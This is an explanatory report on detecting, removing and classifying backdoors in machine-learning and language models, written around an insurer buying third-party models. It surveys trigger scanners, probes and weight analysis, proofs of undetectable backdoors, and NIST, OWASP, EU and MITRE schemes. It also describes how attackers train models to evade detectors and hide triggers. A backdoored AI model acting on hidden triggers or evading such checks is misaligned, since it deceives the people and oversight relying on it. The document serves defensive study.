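In a clean model, turning every picture into a speed-limit sign usually means changing much of the image. In a backdoored one, a patch the size of the attacker's sticker may be enough. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the patch sizes for all classes and flags any class whose patch is unusually small:

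anomaly index = |patch size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign other images to that class. It then calculates how far each patch's size is from the median size and divides that by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the patch sizes from their own median. It treats a patch that is smaller than the median as suspicious if the resulting index is above 2. For example, if the median patch covers 75 pixels, the MAD is 8 and the patch for speed-limit signs covers 12 pixels, the index for that patch is 63 / (1.4826 × 8), or about 5.3.

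The defender needs some clean images and must be able to calculate gradients through the model. The basic search looks for a patch that works on every image, so it can miss a backdoor like the one in *BadNets*, which relabeled only stop signs. Searching for each pair of classes separately takes far longer, because 40 classes form 1,560 ordered pairs.

The search is harder still for language models, because it relies on small adjustments, which can be made to pixels but not to words. A language model also has no short list of classes to go through, since an attacker could want it to produce any text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) notes that in an earlier public competition on finding triggers planted in language models, gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of them, which was no better than sampling random sentences.

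### The TrojAI program

The largest public effort to find backdoors was TrojAI, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020 with detecting backdoors and expanded in 2022 to include removing them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) divides the program's detectors into two main types.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a set of reference models, but it performs much worse on large, complex models. Khilar cites a separate study that found a similar drop with backdoored adapters. The score for telling them from clean adapters was perfect on a 1.5-billion-parameter model but only 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter model, where guessing would score 0.5.

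Trigger inversion, the approach Neural Cleanse takes, needs much more computing power. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitions, especially as the models grew. In their summary, they rank the two approaches without giving detection or false-alarm rates, and they warn that a detector built for images often fails on text.

The program also found "natural trojans". A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut like a planted trigger. A detector that finds such a shortcut has found a real weakness, even if nobody tampered with the model. The insurer would have reason to avoid the model, but not to accuse its publisher of tampering.

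Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for today's large language models because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In February 2026 researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that avoids much of this search by getting the model to reveal its trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often memorize the poisoned examples they learned from. Their scanner works in four steps:

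1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue. The model writes what it expects a user to say, which is often a poisoned example complete with its trigger. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in the results.
3. It tries pieces of these strings as triggers and scores each one.
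4. It compares the model's replies with and without the ten best candidates, and flags the model if any of them changes the replies enough.

The score in the third step combines three signs of an active backdoor, averaged over a few ordinary prompts:

L(x) = average of (γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence)

A low score means x is likely to be a trigger. L_attention is low when the model pays little attention to x while processing the rest of the prompt, which suggests a trigger because backdoored models tend to process triggers almost separately from other text. L_entropy is low when the model assigns unusually high probability to a few next tokens. L_divergence is low when x makes the model's normal reply improbable. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term.

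The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned. In 41 of the models, the trigger produced a fixed sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of them (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger in five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

Part of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. They acknowledge, though, that an attacker could train the model to ignore partial triggers.

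The scanner needs the model's files and enough computing power to run the model, but no training data, clean copy or knowledge of the trigger. Its last step also needs a way to measure harm. The researchers used one test for fixed sentences and a security analyzer for code, so a backdoor that approved false insurance claims would need its own test.

Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. Even at a rate of 1%, a hub that scanned a million clean models would have 10,000 false alarms to investigate.

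### Independent checks on trigger searches

A trigger that is a topic rather than a fixed phrase may not leak this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it as a prompt. The experiment used a single sampling setting and short outputs, so it tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner but not the full scanner.

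*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger test set of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It assumes the defender knows what bad behavior to look for but has no clean copy of the model. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it. They found other strings that bypassed the model's safety training, which is evidence of a weakness but not of a backdoor.

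Trying tokens one by one worked better. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger on roughly 150 prompts each, then ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behavior. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. A defender who didn't know the trigger would do worse, because the researchers had put it on the list. The method also needs about 3.6 million replies to test for one-token triggers, and pairs of the same 24,000 tokens would give 576 million candidates.

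Some backdoored models were so easy to manipulate that the trigger did not stand out. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to label harmful requests as safe, 97% of random tokens also changed the label. An insurer should reject such a model even if no one planted a trigger in it.

### Reading weights and internal activity

Khilar's method looks for a trigger in the weights without running the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of the clean base model from those of the fine-tuned one, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, so the method compares each token's score sₜ with its scores in a few clean fine-tunes of the same base:

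zₜ = (sₜ − mean of clean scores) / (standard deviation of clean scores)

The token with the highest zₜ is the best candidate. On two models of about 360 million parameters, this token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar added a training penalty that kept the trigger's score low. The method then failed on all eight models, while the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't change.

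Other tests examine activations, the numbers a model calculates as it processes a prompt. A simple test called a linear probe records activations for pairs of contrasting texts, such as the same question answered yes and no, and finds the direction in which the two sets differ. It then measures how far the activations for a new prompt lie in that direction. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes that detected when models with planted backdoors were about to misbehave. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without it, a probe ranked the one with the trigger as more suspicious over 99% of the time, even when the contrasting texts were unrelated to the trigger.

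These probes need a prompt that contains the trigger, so they are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking it beforehand. Detecting a trigger also may not be enough to stop the behavior it causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German on a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing some other features did prevent the switch.

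Attackers can also train a model to keep its activations normal on ordinary prompts. Hughes and colleagues tried this on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Backdoors that made replies negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding an 8-billion-parameter model that the training ruined. The success rate of backdoors that turned off refusals fell from 39% to 9%. Hiding a backdoor this way therefore makes it less effective, at least for some behaviors.

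| Method | Backdoors found | False alarms | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 with fixed output; 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models | The model's files, and a test for the harmful behavior |
| Trying tokens one by one (Hughes and colleagues) | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Many harmless tokens also scored high in some models | The model, the behavior to look for, and the trigger on the list |
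| Weight comparison (Khilar) | 14 of 14; 0 of 8 after a targeted attack | 0 of 6 clean models in a related test | The suspect's weights, the base model and about five clean fine-tunes |
| Tanveer's scanner | 4 of 5, with the fifth rated "suspicious" | All 17 clean models rated "suspicious" | The model's files; a clean copy is optional |

The figures come from different models and backdoors, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Researchers planted nearly all of these backdoors themselves, and *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found that a detector's success depends heavily on how intensely the attacker trained the model. In Tanveer's results, the scanner singled out most of the bad files, which would help an investigator. But it rated no models clean, so an insurer that required a clean rating could not have approved any.

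### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests will not solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount.

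The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from one without a backdoor noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The paper's two main results differ in what the examiner is allowed to do.

In the first case, the examiner can send the model inputs and see its answers but cannot look inside it. The company adds a check to the model that treats part of each input as a digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the check changes the answer. Only someone with the company's key can make a valid signature, so nobody else can find an input that triggers the change. This works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse) exist. Someone who read the model's code could still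 notice the signature check.

In the second, the examiner has everything: the architecture, the weights and the training data. The result applies to a simple kind of network called random Fourier features, which decides by the sign of a sum:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ from data. The dishonest company draws gᵢ and bᵢ from a distribution that looks random, but in which every gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half for a secret key k. Adding k to any input therefore moves each cosine by half a cycle. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does their sum, which reverses the decision.

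To detect the backdoor, the examiner would have to distinguish these numbers from truly random ones. This is the continuous learning with errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain problems of finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers rely on the same lattice problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction, based on a different assumption, for another one-layer network.

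### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem rules out a scanner that can certify every possible model as clean, but it does not show that every backdoor can escape detection. The result for an examiner with full access covers networks with one layer of random, untrained features. Training a language model, by contrast, adjusts nearly all the weights across many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor would survive further training.

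A developer can provably rebuild any network so that further training has no effect on it, which would preserve a backdoor of the first kind. But a company that fine-tuned such a model would probably notice that the training had changed nothing.

A real attacker usually can't choose a model's random numbers so precisely, and instead plants the backdoor by training on poisoned examples. In a 2026 paper described by Khilar, Kaneko argues that this difference is crucial because training can install a trigger only if the model can learn to recognize it, and someone with the weights can then reconstruct it. By the same argument, training could not teach a model to recognize a trigger with the cryptographic protection the theorem requires. Khilar's results fit this argument, but they come from small models, and the targeted attack shows that a particular method can miss a trigger that may be recoverable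 in principle.

Later work has extended the theorem. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, using a form of program obfuscation that is still far too slow for practical use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes backdoors in pretrained image classifiers, which are closer to real systems.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger kind of undetectability for some deep networks, in which even an examiner with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the backdoored model from a clean one. The first layer has to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The model gives nearly the same output for x and x + z, where z is the attacker's secret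 key, although the two inputs are far apart. The attacker can therefore disguise one input as another, but cannot choose any output they like.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in the 2022 lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the attacker's, so the key gives its owner no advantage.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

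*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove even an undetectable backdoor by comparing this to washing germs off one's hands without seeing them.

Suppose a model should calculate a function for which f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), using numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. An attacker has corrupted 1% of the inputs, including one called x. Instead of asking the model for f(x), the defender picks a random number r and calculates

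f(x + r) − f(r)

x + r and r are each equally likely to be any input, so each has a 1% chance of being corrupted. The result is wrong at most 2% of the time, even though the model's direct answer for x is always wrong. If the defender repeats this nine times with new random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of an error is less than one in a million.

The method depends on a known relationship between the correct answers for different inputs. The 2024 paper proves that versions of it work for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions, including small decision trees. No such relationship is known for insurance letters, where the correct decision on one claim can't be calculated from the decisions on other, randomly chosen claims.

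An older method adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. The 2022 paper proves that this can neutralize a backdoor if the attacker's changes to the input are smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can use larger changes. The 2024 paper adds that a malicious trainer can make the model give the wrong answer for every input near a chosen one, including the noisy copies.

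Practical methods for language models have no such proofs. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses internal mechanisms that different backdoors share, much as the experiments with a second, known backdoor did. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of the model in the hope of removing the backdoor. Removing half the attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to one another) cut the success rate of attacks on refusals from about 21% to 10%, but also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by a quarter. Heavier pruning sometimes strengthened backdoors that made replies negative.

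A defender who has found part of a trigger can delete it from incoming text. In Khilar's tests on six backdoors, removing one recovered token from each prompt lowered attack success from 100% to an average of 5%, with no loss of accuracy. Editing the weights instead lowered it to 10%. The filter has to run everywhere the company uses the model, and it doesn't block triggers that nobody has found. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model remains an unsolved problem.

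### Treating the model as an untrusted part

Since no test can rule out every backdoor, the insurer should build its system assuming that the model may misbehave. Goldwasser and colleagues similarly wrote in 2022 that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. Reese and colleagues recommend layers of protection, including checking a model's origin, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring it in use.

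The insurer can start by running the model on an isolated machine that holds no passwords and can't connect to the internet. A model that sorts letters only needs to read one letter and return one label. If it has no access to the customer database or the payment system, a backdoor can't copy customer records or pay a claim directly.

When a model needs tools, a separate program should decide which of its requests to carry out. Tanveer points out that a model only writes requests as text, which other software can reject. For the insurer's email assistant, that program could allow replies only to the customer who wrote in, whatever address the model supplied. The rules have to be in ordinary code that the model can't change. An instruction in the prompt is weaker protection because a backdoored model may ignore it.

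The insurer can also check the model's answers with software that rejects any label not on the approved list and sends large claims to a person. A backdoor that approves small false claims would pass both checks, so staff could also review a random 5% of approvals. If an attacker submitted 100 triggered claims, staff would have a 99.4% chance of reviewing at least one. Unlike tests before deployment, these reviews can include letters the attacker actually sends. A single triggered claim would still have a 95% chance of not being reviewed, so the insurer should limit how much it will pay without a person's approval.

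## How NIST, OWASP, national agencies and EU law classify these threats

If the insurer finds a backdoor in its claims model, it will have to describe it to its supplier, its auditors and perhaps a regulator. They may each use a different scheme, and because the schemes sort attacks by different features, one attack can have several correct labels. NIST starts with the attacker's goals and capabilities. A group of national cyber agencies goes through the components that a buyer acquires. OWASP, the security nonprofit behind CycloneDX, ranks the risks to an application, and EU law sets duties for companies that supply certain AI systems.

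### NIST's five criteria

NIST published the current edition of NIST AI 100-2, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, in March 2025. It classifies attacks by five criteria, which the table applies to a claims model that an attacker has trained to approve any letter containing a trigger.

| Criterion | Possible answers | The backdoored claims model |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI system | Predictive or generative | A generative model doing a predictive task |
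| Stage of the attack | Training or deployment | Training, with the trigger arriving in deployment |
| Attacker's goal | To damage availability, integrity or privacy, or to enable misuse | Integrity |
| Attacker's capabilities | Control of the training data, the model, its source code or its inputs, among others | Control of the model and of some letters |
| Attacker's knowledge | Full, partial or minimal | Full |

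Predictive AI assigns labels or numbers, while generative AI produces content such as text. An availability attack stops people from getting useful service from a system. An integrity attack makes the system produce the results the attacker wants, and a privacy attack extracts information that should stay secret. Misuse, which applies only to generative AI, means getting around the restrictions a system's owner has placed on it.

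### A supply chain class with one member

The taxonomy's index gives each class of attack a code beginning with NISTAML. Four of its five main classes correspond to the attacker's goals: availability (NISTAML.01), integrity (.02), privacy (.03) and misuse (.04). The fifth, supply chain attacks (NISTAML.05), describes how an attack reaches its victim. An attack that arrives through the supply chain also has a goal, so it can belong to two classes. The taxonomy's diagrams group attacks by goal and have no group for the supply chain.

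NIST's index lists only one attack in the supply chain class, model poisoning (NISTAML.051). For predictive AI, it also lists model poisoning under availability (NISTAML.011) and integrity (NISTAML.026).

Most research on model poisoning concerns federated learning, in which several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. This helps explain the two extra codes. Ten insurers, for example, could each train on their own letters and send the resulting weight changes to a central server, which would combine them. A dishonest insurer could send harmful changes. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker usually has to control a large share of the participants to make the shared model worse for everyone (coded .011). A compromised participant can also plant a backdoor (coded .026), but most such backdoors fade unless the attacker keeps taking part.

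For the insurer's downloaded model, .051 is the closest fit because the tampering came from a supplier. An analyst could add .026 to record that the attack was on integrity, but not if they class the model as generative, because the generative half of the index lists model poisoning only as .051. In that case, they would need another code for the effect, such as backdoor poisoning (.023).

Data poisoning is harder to find in the index. Vassilev and colleagues discuss it under supply chain attacks, next to model poisoning, because developers gather training data from many sources they don't control. For example, the publisher of a dataset may supply only a list of web addresses, and an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can replace its pages with poisoned text. Yet the index lists data poisoning (.013) under availability and, for generative AI, integrity. An organization that searched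 its records for the supply chain code, NISTAML.05, would miss this attack unless an analyst had added that code by hand.

| Code | Name | Where the index lists it |
|---|---|---|
| NISTAML.011 | Model poisoning | Availability, for predictive AI |
| NISTAML.013 | Data poisoning | Availability; also integrity for generative AI |
| NISTAML.023 | Backdoor poisoning | Integrity; also privacy for generative AI |
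| NISTAML.024 | Targeted poisoning | Integrity |
| NISTAML.026 | Model poisoning | Integrity, for predictive AI |
| NISTAML.051 | Model poisoning | Supply chain, for both types of AI |

The codes are also inconsistent. Clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker can change training examples but not their labels, has the same code (.012) under both availability and integrity, while model poisoning has a different code in each class. The index lists "Training data attacks" (.037) under privacy, so a reader would assume the code means stealing training data. But in the text, .037 marks a passage about attacks during training, including data poisoning and maliciously built third-party models. Incident reports that use these codes should also describe the attack in words.

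### Where NIST leaves malicious code

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that AI inherits the weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain, such as reliance on third-party packages, and they call these risks critical. But their taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning.

A backdoor trained into the weights meets this condition because it works through what the model has learned. A pickle file that starts a program does not, because the program would run even if the file contained no model, as with the 10-kilobyte file posing as Qwen2. By the same reasoning, a stolen publisher account or a look-alike name falls outside the taxonomy unless the attacker uses it to deliver a poisoned model.

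One good reason to draw the line here is that security teams already have names and defenses for programs that steal passwords, and they gain little from a second set of codes for the same programs inside model files. But a buyer who used NIST's index as a checklist for downloaded models would overlook malicious code, which is what researchers have mostly found in real attacks on model hubs.

The taxonomy's passage on supply chain model poisoning is ambiguous. It refers to models and components "poisoned with malicious code", which could include a malicious pickle file. The example that follows suggests a narrower meaning, in which the harm reaches the victim through the model's learned behavior. In this example, the Dropout Attack, the attacker interferes with the training software to manipulate the random choices made during training, so that the finished model does worse on certain classes.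 The narrower reading fits the taxonomy's stated scope better, although the text doesn't rule out the broader one.

Backdoors in a model's architecture also fit the existing categories poorly. Vassilev and colleagues discuss them under backdoor poisoning, although an attacker can build one from fixed operations that involve no learning. Attacks that appear only after quantization have no classification code of their own.

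### The error on page x

On June 3, 2025, NIST added a notice to its web page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, reporting an error on page x. The notice does not describe the error but refers readers to a separate list of changes planned for a future revision.

The index begins on page x, which lists all the codes for predictive AI and the first few for generative AI. The supply chain class for generative AI is on the next page. Anyone copying codes from page x should check them against the text. The model poisoning codes (.011, .026 and .051) are the same in both places, so the error probably doesn't affect them.

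### The joint guidance by national agencies

Australia published the joint guidance of March 2026, which NCSC New Zealand and agencies from six other countries co-signed. The agencies divide the AI supply chain into five parts: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. For each part, they describe the risks, suggest questions to ask a supplier, and recommend protective measures.

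This arrangement suits a buyer, who knows what it is acquiring but not who might attack it. The insurer could send the questions about models to the supplier of its claims model and the questions about third-party services to its cloud provider.

The agencies list four risks to models and match each to NIST's codes.

| Risk to models | NIST codes |
|---|---|
| Malicious code in a saved model or in scripts that come with it | "Part of NISTAML.05" |
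| Model poisoning | NISTAML.011, .026 and .051 |
| Malware hidden in a model's weights or metadata | "Part of NISTAML.05" |
| Inputs designed to fool the model | NISTAML.022 and .025 |

The agencies used the words "part of" to work around a gap in NIST's index. The only attack listed under NISTAML.05 is model poisoning, which does not describe a file that installs malware. The agencies therefore matched malicious code to the class as a whole, even though the taxonomy's stated scope excludes most malicious code. This is sensible for buyers, who have to check the same download for both malware and poisoning. But a count of incidents coded NISTAML.05 could mix infected files with poisoned models, depending on who assigned the codes.

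NCSC New Zealand and the other agencies use "model poisoning" for any malicious modification of a model, whether it degrades the model, biases it or plants a backdoor. They classify data poisoning separately, under data, with five NIST codes (.012, .013, .021, .023 and .024). If a publisher unknowingly trained a model on poisoned web pages, the cause would fall under data, even though the damage would reach the insurer in a model. Poor or biased data has no NIST code because it is not an intentional attack.

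Some advice relevant to models appears outside the part of the guidance on models. The agencies mention look-alike names under software, for example, although attackers have also used them for models. In the part on models, the agencies do advise buyers to use reputable sources and to treat everything from the web as untrusted.

Most of the recommended measures for models agree with the experimental evidence. They include file formats that can't run code, signatures and hashes, and a register of the exact versions that staff have tested and approved. The agencies also suggest pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model to disrupt hidden malware and some kinds of poisoning, but warn that this often makes the model perform worse. These steps are unreliable, because hardened backdoors often survive fine-tuning, and compressing a model by quantization can activate an attack. The insurer should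 therefore test the model again after any of these steps.

### OWASP's 2025 supply chain entry

OWASP's GenAI Security Project maintains the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of security risks for software built on large language models. The list has no legal force, but Respan (2026), a company that sells attack testing for AI agents, says auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline.

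OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* covers much more than NIST's class. It includes tampered models, malicious adapters, hijacked conversion services and outdated software packages, so malicious code is clearly within its scope. It also includes risks that need no attacker, such as conflicting licenses, unmaintained models, and suppliers changing their terms to allow training on customers' data. A finding labeled LLM03:2025 could therefore refer to a remote access trojan or a missing license.

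The entry's 13 scenarios include PoisonGPT, the malicious PyTorch dependency and HiddenLayer's attack on the safetensors conversion service. In another, a publisher withdraws the popular model WizardLM, and an attacker uploads a fake with the same name that contains malware and backdoors. In a scenario close to the insurer's situation, an attacker fine-tunes a popular model to do well on insurance tasks and score highly on safety benchmarks, but removes important safety features and adds narrow triggers. The attacker then publishes it on Hugging Face, where users trust it because of its scores.

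The next entry in that edition is LLM04:2025, Data and Model Poisoning. OWASP defines data poisoning as manipulating the data used for pretraining, fine-tuning or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It says that this entry and LLM03 share some risks, and that LLM03 concentrates on their supply chain aspect.

The supply chain entry also covers a good deal of poisoning. It lists ROME as a way to tamper with a model directly, and one of its scenarios involves a poisoned public dataset that makes fine-tuned models favor certain companies. The insurer could correctly file a backdoored download under either entry.

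### What changed in the 2026 edition

OWASP (2026) released the next edition on August 3, 2026. Both entries kept their names but moved down one place, so their codes changed. A code without a year is now ambiguous (see the list of editions in Respan's guide).

| Code | 2023 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
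| LLM04 | Model Denial of Service | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
| LLM05 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |

If the insurer's contract requires its supplier to address "LLM04", the supplier could read this as poisoning or as the whole supply chain, depending on the edition of OWASP's list. The joint guidance recommends the list but links to the 2025 edition.

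According to Respan, LLM04:2026 (Supply Chain) covers training data, base models, adapters, conversion pipelines and the platforms that models run on. It now also covers model files that are not what their publisher or page claimed. The fake Qwen2 repositories would fit this description.

LLM05:2026 (Data and Model Poisoning) applies wherever a system takes in, transforms, retrieves or reuses data. Respan lists pretraining, fine-tuning, embedding creation, retrieval (when a model looks up documents to answer a question) and model distribution. The entry now also covers what OWASP calls fine-tuning subversion, the use of fine-tuning to remove a model's safety behavior or install triggers. The insurance scenario from the 2025 supply chain entry closely matches this, so an analyst might now file it under poisoning instead.

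As a rule of thumb, the 2026 Supply Chain entry applies if the insurer received something other than what it thought it was getting, and the Data and Model Poisoning entry applies if someone manipulated the data or the model to change the model's behavior. Many attacks fit both. For example, an impostor who publishes a backdoored copy of a well-known model deceives the buyer about its origin and alters its behavior. OWASP's poisoning entry also includes the distribution of models, so the overlap remains and the insurer should record both codes.

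### Votes and incidents

OWASP ranked earlier editions of its LLM Top 10 by a vote of practitioners, and for 2026 it also used a record of real incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary that quotes the OWASP document, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents and found enough detail in 6,639 (86%) to classify them. The vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

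With these weights, incident data can change an entry's rank, but the votes count for more. Suppose each risk had a vote score and an incident score, both from 0 to 10. A risk with a vote score of 9 and an incident score of 1 would have a combined score of 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1, or 7. A risk with a vote score of 6 and an incident score of 9 would have 6.75 and rank lower.

Prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions, came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten by number of incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to prevent it, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That is plausible, but the low count could also mean that the voters overestimate the risk.

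The disagreement was reversed for misinformation, meaning false output that people or programs rely on. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record. It rose from ninth to seventh.

Excessive Agency, which covers models with more permissions or independence than they need, rose from sixth to third and pushed Supply Chain and Data and Model Poisoning down one place each. Supply Chain still ranks just above Data and Model Poisoning, so the drop is not evidence that either risk has become smaller.

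The incident record is probably a weak guide to attacks on third-party models. It draws on public vulnerability databases, which mainly list flaws in products, such as the one in the transformers library that let a model's configuration run outside code. Malicious repositories on a hub usually aren't listed because the hub just removes them. Undetected backdoors can't appear in any database, so a small number of recorded poisonings would not show that poisoning is rare.

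### OWASP's mappings and its list for agents

In the 2025 edition, each entry had its own links to other frameworks. The 2026 edition replaces them with one appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks and gives the version of each. Invicti lists them:

- from MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization: ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE
- from NIST: the AI Risk Management Framework and NIST AI 600-1, its companion document on generative AI
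- from OWASP itself: the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, the GenAI Data Security guide and the AI Vulnerability Scoring System
- from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group: the AI Controls Matrix

OWASP's description of the edition mentions mappings to "NIST", but the two NIST documents in the appendix are about managing risk. The appendix does not include NIST AI 100-2, the taxonomy of attacks, so it has no NISTAML codes and does not match LLM05:2026 to NISTAML.051, although both have model poisoning in their names. In September, OWASP (2026) also announced a separate crosswalk that connects its guidance to established security, risk and compliance frameworks.

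OWASP first published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list has its own supply chain entry, ASI04, which covers the tools, plugins, prompts and other agents that an agent obtains from third parties, sometimes while it is running. According to Invicti, the LLM list applies when a model is a component of an application, and the agentic list applies when the model acts through tools and keeps memories between sessions. The insurer's letter sorter falls under the LLM list, and its email assistant falls under both. A backdoor in the assistant's model would therefore belong under LLM05:2026, and a malicious email plugin under ASI04.

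### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

Unlike the other schemes, the EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control AI-specific threats, namely data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make a model make a mistake, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

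It describes model poisoning as manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training". This covers a base model that the insurer downloads and fine-tunes. It less clearly covers a model the insurer uses unchanged, since no further training takes place. The general duty to resist attacks would still apply to such a model and to malicious code in a model file, which the list does not name.

The duty falls on the provider of a high-risk system, which is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Under the Act, high-risk systems are certain safety components of regulated products and systems for uses listed in an annex, such as assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A model that only sorts letters about broken windshields would probably not be high-risk. An insurer that built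 its own system to price health policies would be the provider, even if someone else supplied the model.

Publishing a model on a hub does not by itself make someone the provider of a high-risk system. The Act generally requires the provider of such a system to have written agreements with its component suppliers, so that it gets the information and technical help it needs. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. The insurer, which remains responsible for the finished system, therefore can't assume that the maker of a free adapter owes it any help.

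Under the text adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from August 2, 2026 for the uses listed in the annex, and from August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. Providers can find the current dates in the Act's consolidated text, since many older guides still give the original ones.

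## How MITRE ATLAS classifies these threats

MITRE ATLAS breaks an attack into steps and gives each step its own code, so one attack on the insurer's claims model would get several codes. By contrast, NIST sorts attacks mainly by the attacker's goal, and OWASP ranks kinds of risk.

MITRE began ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) in 2020 and modeled it on ATT&CK, its older catalog of conventional cyberattacks. The codes and labels below come from release 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), whose newest entries date from July 31, 2026.

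### Tactics, techniques and case studies

A tactic is an attacker's aim at some point in an attack, such as getting into a system (Initial Access), running code there (Execution) or keeping a foothold (Persistence). Of the release's 16 tactics, 14 have a counterpart in ATT&CK, and the other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to AI.

A technique is a way to achieve an aim, and a sub-technique is a narrower version of that technique. One technique can serve several aims. For example, an attacker might bypass a model's safety training to get around its defenses or to gain permissions.

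Each ATLAS code shows the type of entry it refers to. AML.TA0004 is a tactic, AML.T0010 is a technique, and AML.T0010.003 is one of its sub-techniques. After the prefix "AML", M marks a mitigation and CS marks a case study. Dropping the prefix can mislead readers because ATT&CK numbers its tactics differently. For example, TA0002 means Reconnaissance in ATLAS but Execution in ATT&CK.

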